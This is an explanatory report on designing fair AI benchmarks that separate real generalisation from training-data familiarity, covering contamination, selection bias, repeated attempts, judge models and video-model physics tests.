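The tester should publish all four scores, because the same gap can mean different things at different levels. A fall from 90% to 78% more than doubles a model's errors, while a fall from 60% to 48%, also 12 points, raises them by less than a third.

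The calculation requires 200 separate problems. If the tester used 20 problems with ten attempts at each, the results would be much less informative, because an unusually hard problem would make several attempts fail. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same problem, the standard error would be about 10.7 points and the interval would run from −10 to 32. The test could no longer distinguish the model's drop from the human one.

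Repeated attempts also show how consistently a model solves each problem. A model that scores 78% may solve the same 78% of the problems every time, or it may have a 78% chance on each. The first model is much easier to work with once users know which problems it can solve. In 2026, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for benchmark testing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton researchers, who had measured reliability in 14 leading models over more than 500 benchmark runs, replied that accuracy is necessary but not enough and that testers should make reliability a main goal.

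### When nobody outside knows the training data

Testing whether an ability is narrow is hard mainly because outsiders don't know what developers trained a closed model on. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability, but points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model.

In the example, the tester is guessing that the model has seen many rotas and few crop plans. If the developer trained the model on thousands of crop plans, a small gap would not show that planning ability generalises. A large human-adjusted gap is easier to interpret, because the model has trouble with crop plans whether or not it saw them in training.

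Several methods reduce this uncertainty, but none removes it.

| Method | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests | The model memorised the answers | The developer trained on similar tasks |
| Tasks written after training | The model saw these exact tasks | Older tasks were nearly the same |
| Invented rules | The model already knew the rules | It had practised learning rules of that type |
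| Open models with known data | The tester guessed wrongly about the data | Larger closed models behave differently |
| Training on one domain alone | Other new training caused the improvement | The model already had the ability from pre-training |

Private tests depend on trusting whoever holds the questions. *The Benchmark Trap* says that OpenAI's role in FrontierMath stayed secret until the company announced its o3 model, and that it had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. A public body with no stake in the results is a safer choice. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme from July 2026 in which researchers contribute datasets that model developers can't see. NIST tests leading models on the data and sends the researchers the results.

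Writing tasks after a model's training ends rules out direct copying, provided the developer doesn't update the model before the test. But task writers often reuse old ideas, and the experiments with semantic duplicates show that training on a reworded problem can raise scores as much as training on the original. Before using a new problem, the tester could ask a specialist to find the most similar older problem.

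Testers can use invented rules to control how much practice both people and models get. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people learned the made-up verb "blorked" from 12 active sentences. They chose the nouns before and after the verb and were told whether they were right. They then completed 80 active and passive sentences without feedback. The researchers trained language models on the same active sentences. The nouns swap places in a passive sentence, so a person or model that had learned only which noun comes first would get it wrong.

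The verb was new, but the models had been trained on a vast number of other verbs in the passive, so the grammar was familiar. Invented rules can also add separate difficulties. In *Response* (2023), GPT-3 did badly on letter puzzles with an invented alphabet, while people did well. The model may have failed at the analogy or at keeping track of the unfamiliar letter order.

Open training data lets a tester search for similar tasks, but the search can miss some, so a task that seems new may not be. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported scores. The developers had tried to filter out such copies and have since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues' automatic judge also missed 30.4% of one type of duplicate.

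For open models, the best causal evidence comes from training on one domain alone and comparing scores before and after. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend using a related benchmark as a control, and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance. In their own work, Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming test, rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on reworded MBPP problems. They might have missed this transfer if they had used a control on which the model was guessing.

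### Tests that survive because models fail them

Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, the best-known tests will make models look weaker than a fair sample of tests would, even if every result is accurate.

Selecting problems that a model fails can also create a gap within a single test, just as it lowered the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each crop problem. The tester writes 1,000 problems, runs the model once and keeps the 200 or so that it fails. The model's score on these is zero, so there appears to be a 90-point gap if the tester compares it with a score of 90% on unfiltered rota problems. Yet the same model would solve about 80% of the selected crop problems on a second run. In practice, the second score would be lower because some problems are harder than others.

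Choosing problems with one model and testing a different one helps, but models often share weaknesses. Applying the same selection rule to every set is better, and choosing problems without looking at any model's answers is better still.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, shows how to check for this kind of bias. It used models from five families to filter its questions, then compared 15 models from those families with three others on 2,345 questions. It also checked whether any model that had both filtered questions and taken the test scored higher than closely related models. Three outside models are too few for a firm conclusion, but most tests could include a comparison like this with little extra work.

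### When the new tasks become familiar

Once a test is well known, developers can train models on similar tasks, as may have happened with the ARC-AGI puzzles. The gap in scores between familiar and new tasks then closes, either because the models have become more general or because the test's tasks are no longer new to them.

This can happen without anyone training on similar tasks. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark develop methods that suit that benchmark in particular. Each method may be reasonable by itself, but over time researchers choose the methods that fit the test.

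To tell whether models have become more general, the tester can keep a second kind of new task secret. Suppose the crop problems become public, and a year later the developer's next model scores 91% on them, up from 78%. If its score on unpublished seating plans also rises, from 77% to 89%, the model has probably become better at planning in general. If the seating-plan score stays at 77%, the developer has probably trained for crop plans, deliberately or not. The tester can do this only a few times, because a developer who receives the model's answers and scores learns something about the secret tasks each time.

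### Extra steps for video models

With a video model, the tester should first find out whether a language model rewrites the prompts, as one did with Veo 3, and switch the rewriter off if possible. If the service doesn't allow this, the tester can give the same problems to the language model alone to see how many it solves. The tester can also put the full solution in every prompt, which leaves the rewriter little to add, so the test measures only whether the video model can carry the solution out.

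For physics, the tester should change one quantity at a time. To test whether a model can handle unfamiliar speeds, the tester should vary the ball's speed and keep its colour and size, the background and the camera the same. Gao and colleagues design some scenes so that both things being compared appear in the same video. For example, two pendulums of equal length should take the same time to swing even if one is heavier, and this holds even if the video is in slow motion. Another test uses a rolling wheel, which should move forward at its turning speed multiplied by its radius. If the radius is 50 pixels and the wheel turns 0.1 radians per frame, it should advance five pixels per frame.

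Some videos will be impossible to measure, for example because a ball disappears. Gao and colleagues distinguish these from videos with measurably wrong physics. If a tester counts the unmeasurable videos as failures, and unfamiliar scenes produce more of them, part of the generalisation gap will come from poor image quality.

The tester also needs to check the frames between the start and the end. A car may drive through a wall in a fifth of a second, which a tester checking two frames per second could easily miss. He et al. use a model to check four frames per second for broken rules, then eight per second wherever it flags a possible violation. Gemini 3 Flash, used as the judge, agreed with people about which of two videos was better 73.2% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only 47.9% of the time, which is about chance. Testers should check their judge against people on the familiar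 and new sets separately, because a judge that makes more mistakes on unfamiliar scenes can by itself create a gap in scores between the two sets.

Finally, the tester should report single attempts separately from the best of several, because extra attempts can hide a gap between familiar and new problems. Suppose a video model solves each familiar problem on 60% of attempts and each new one on 30%. With ten independent attempts at each problem, it will solve more than 99.9% of the familiar problems and about 97% of the new ones at least once. The gap shrinks from 30 points to about three, although the model is no better at new problems.
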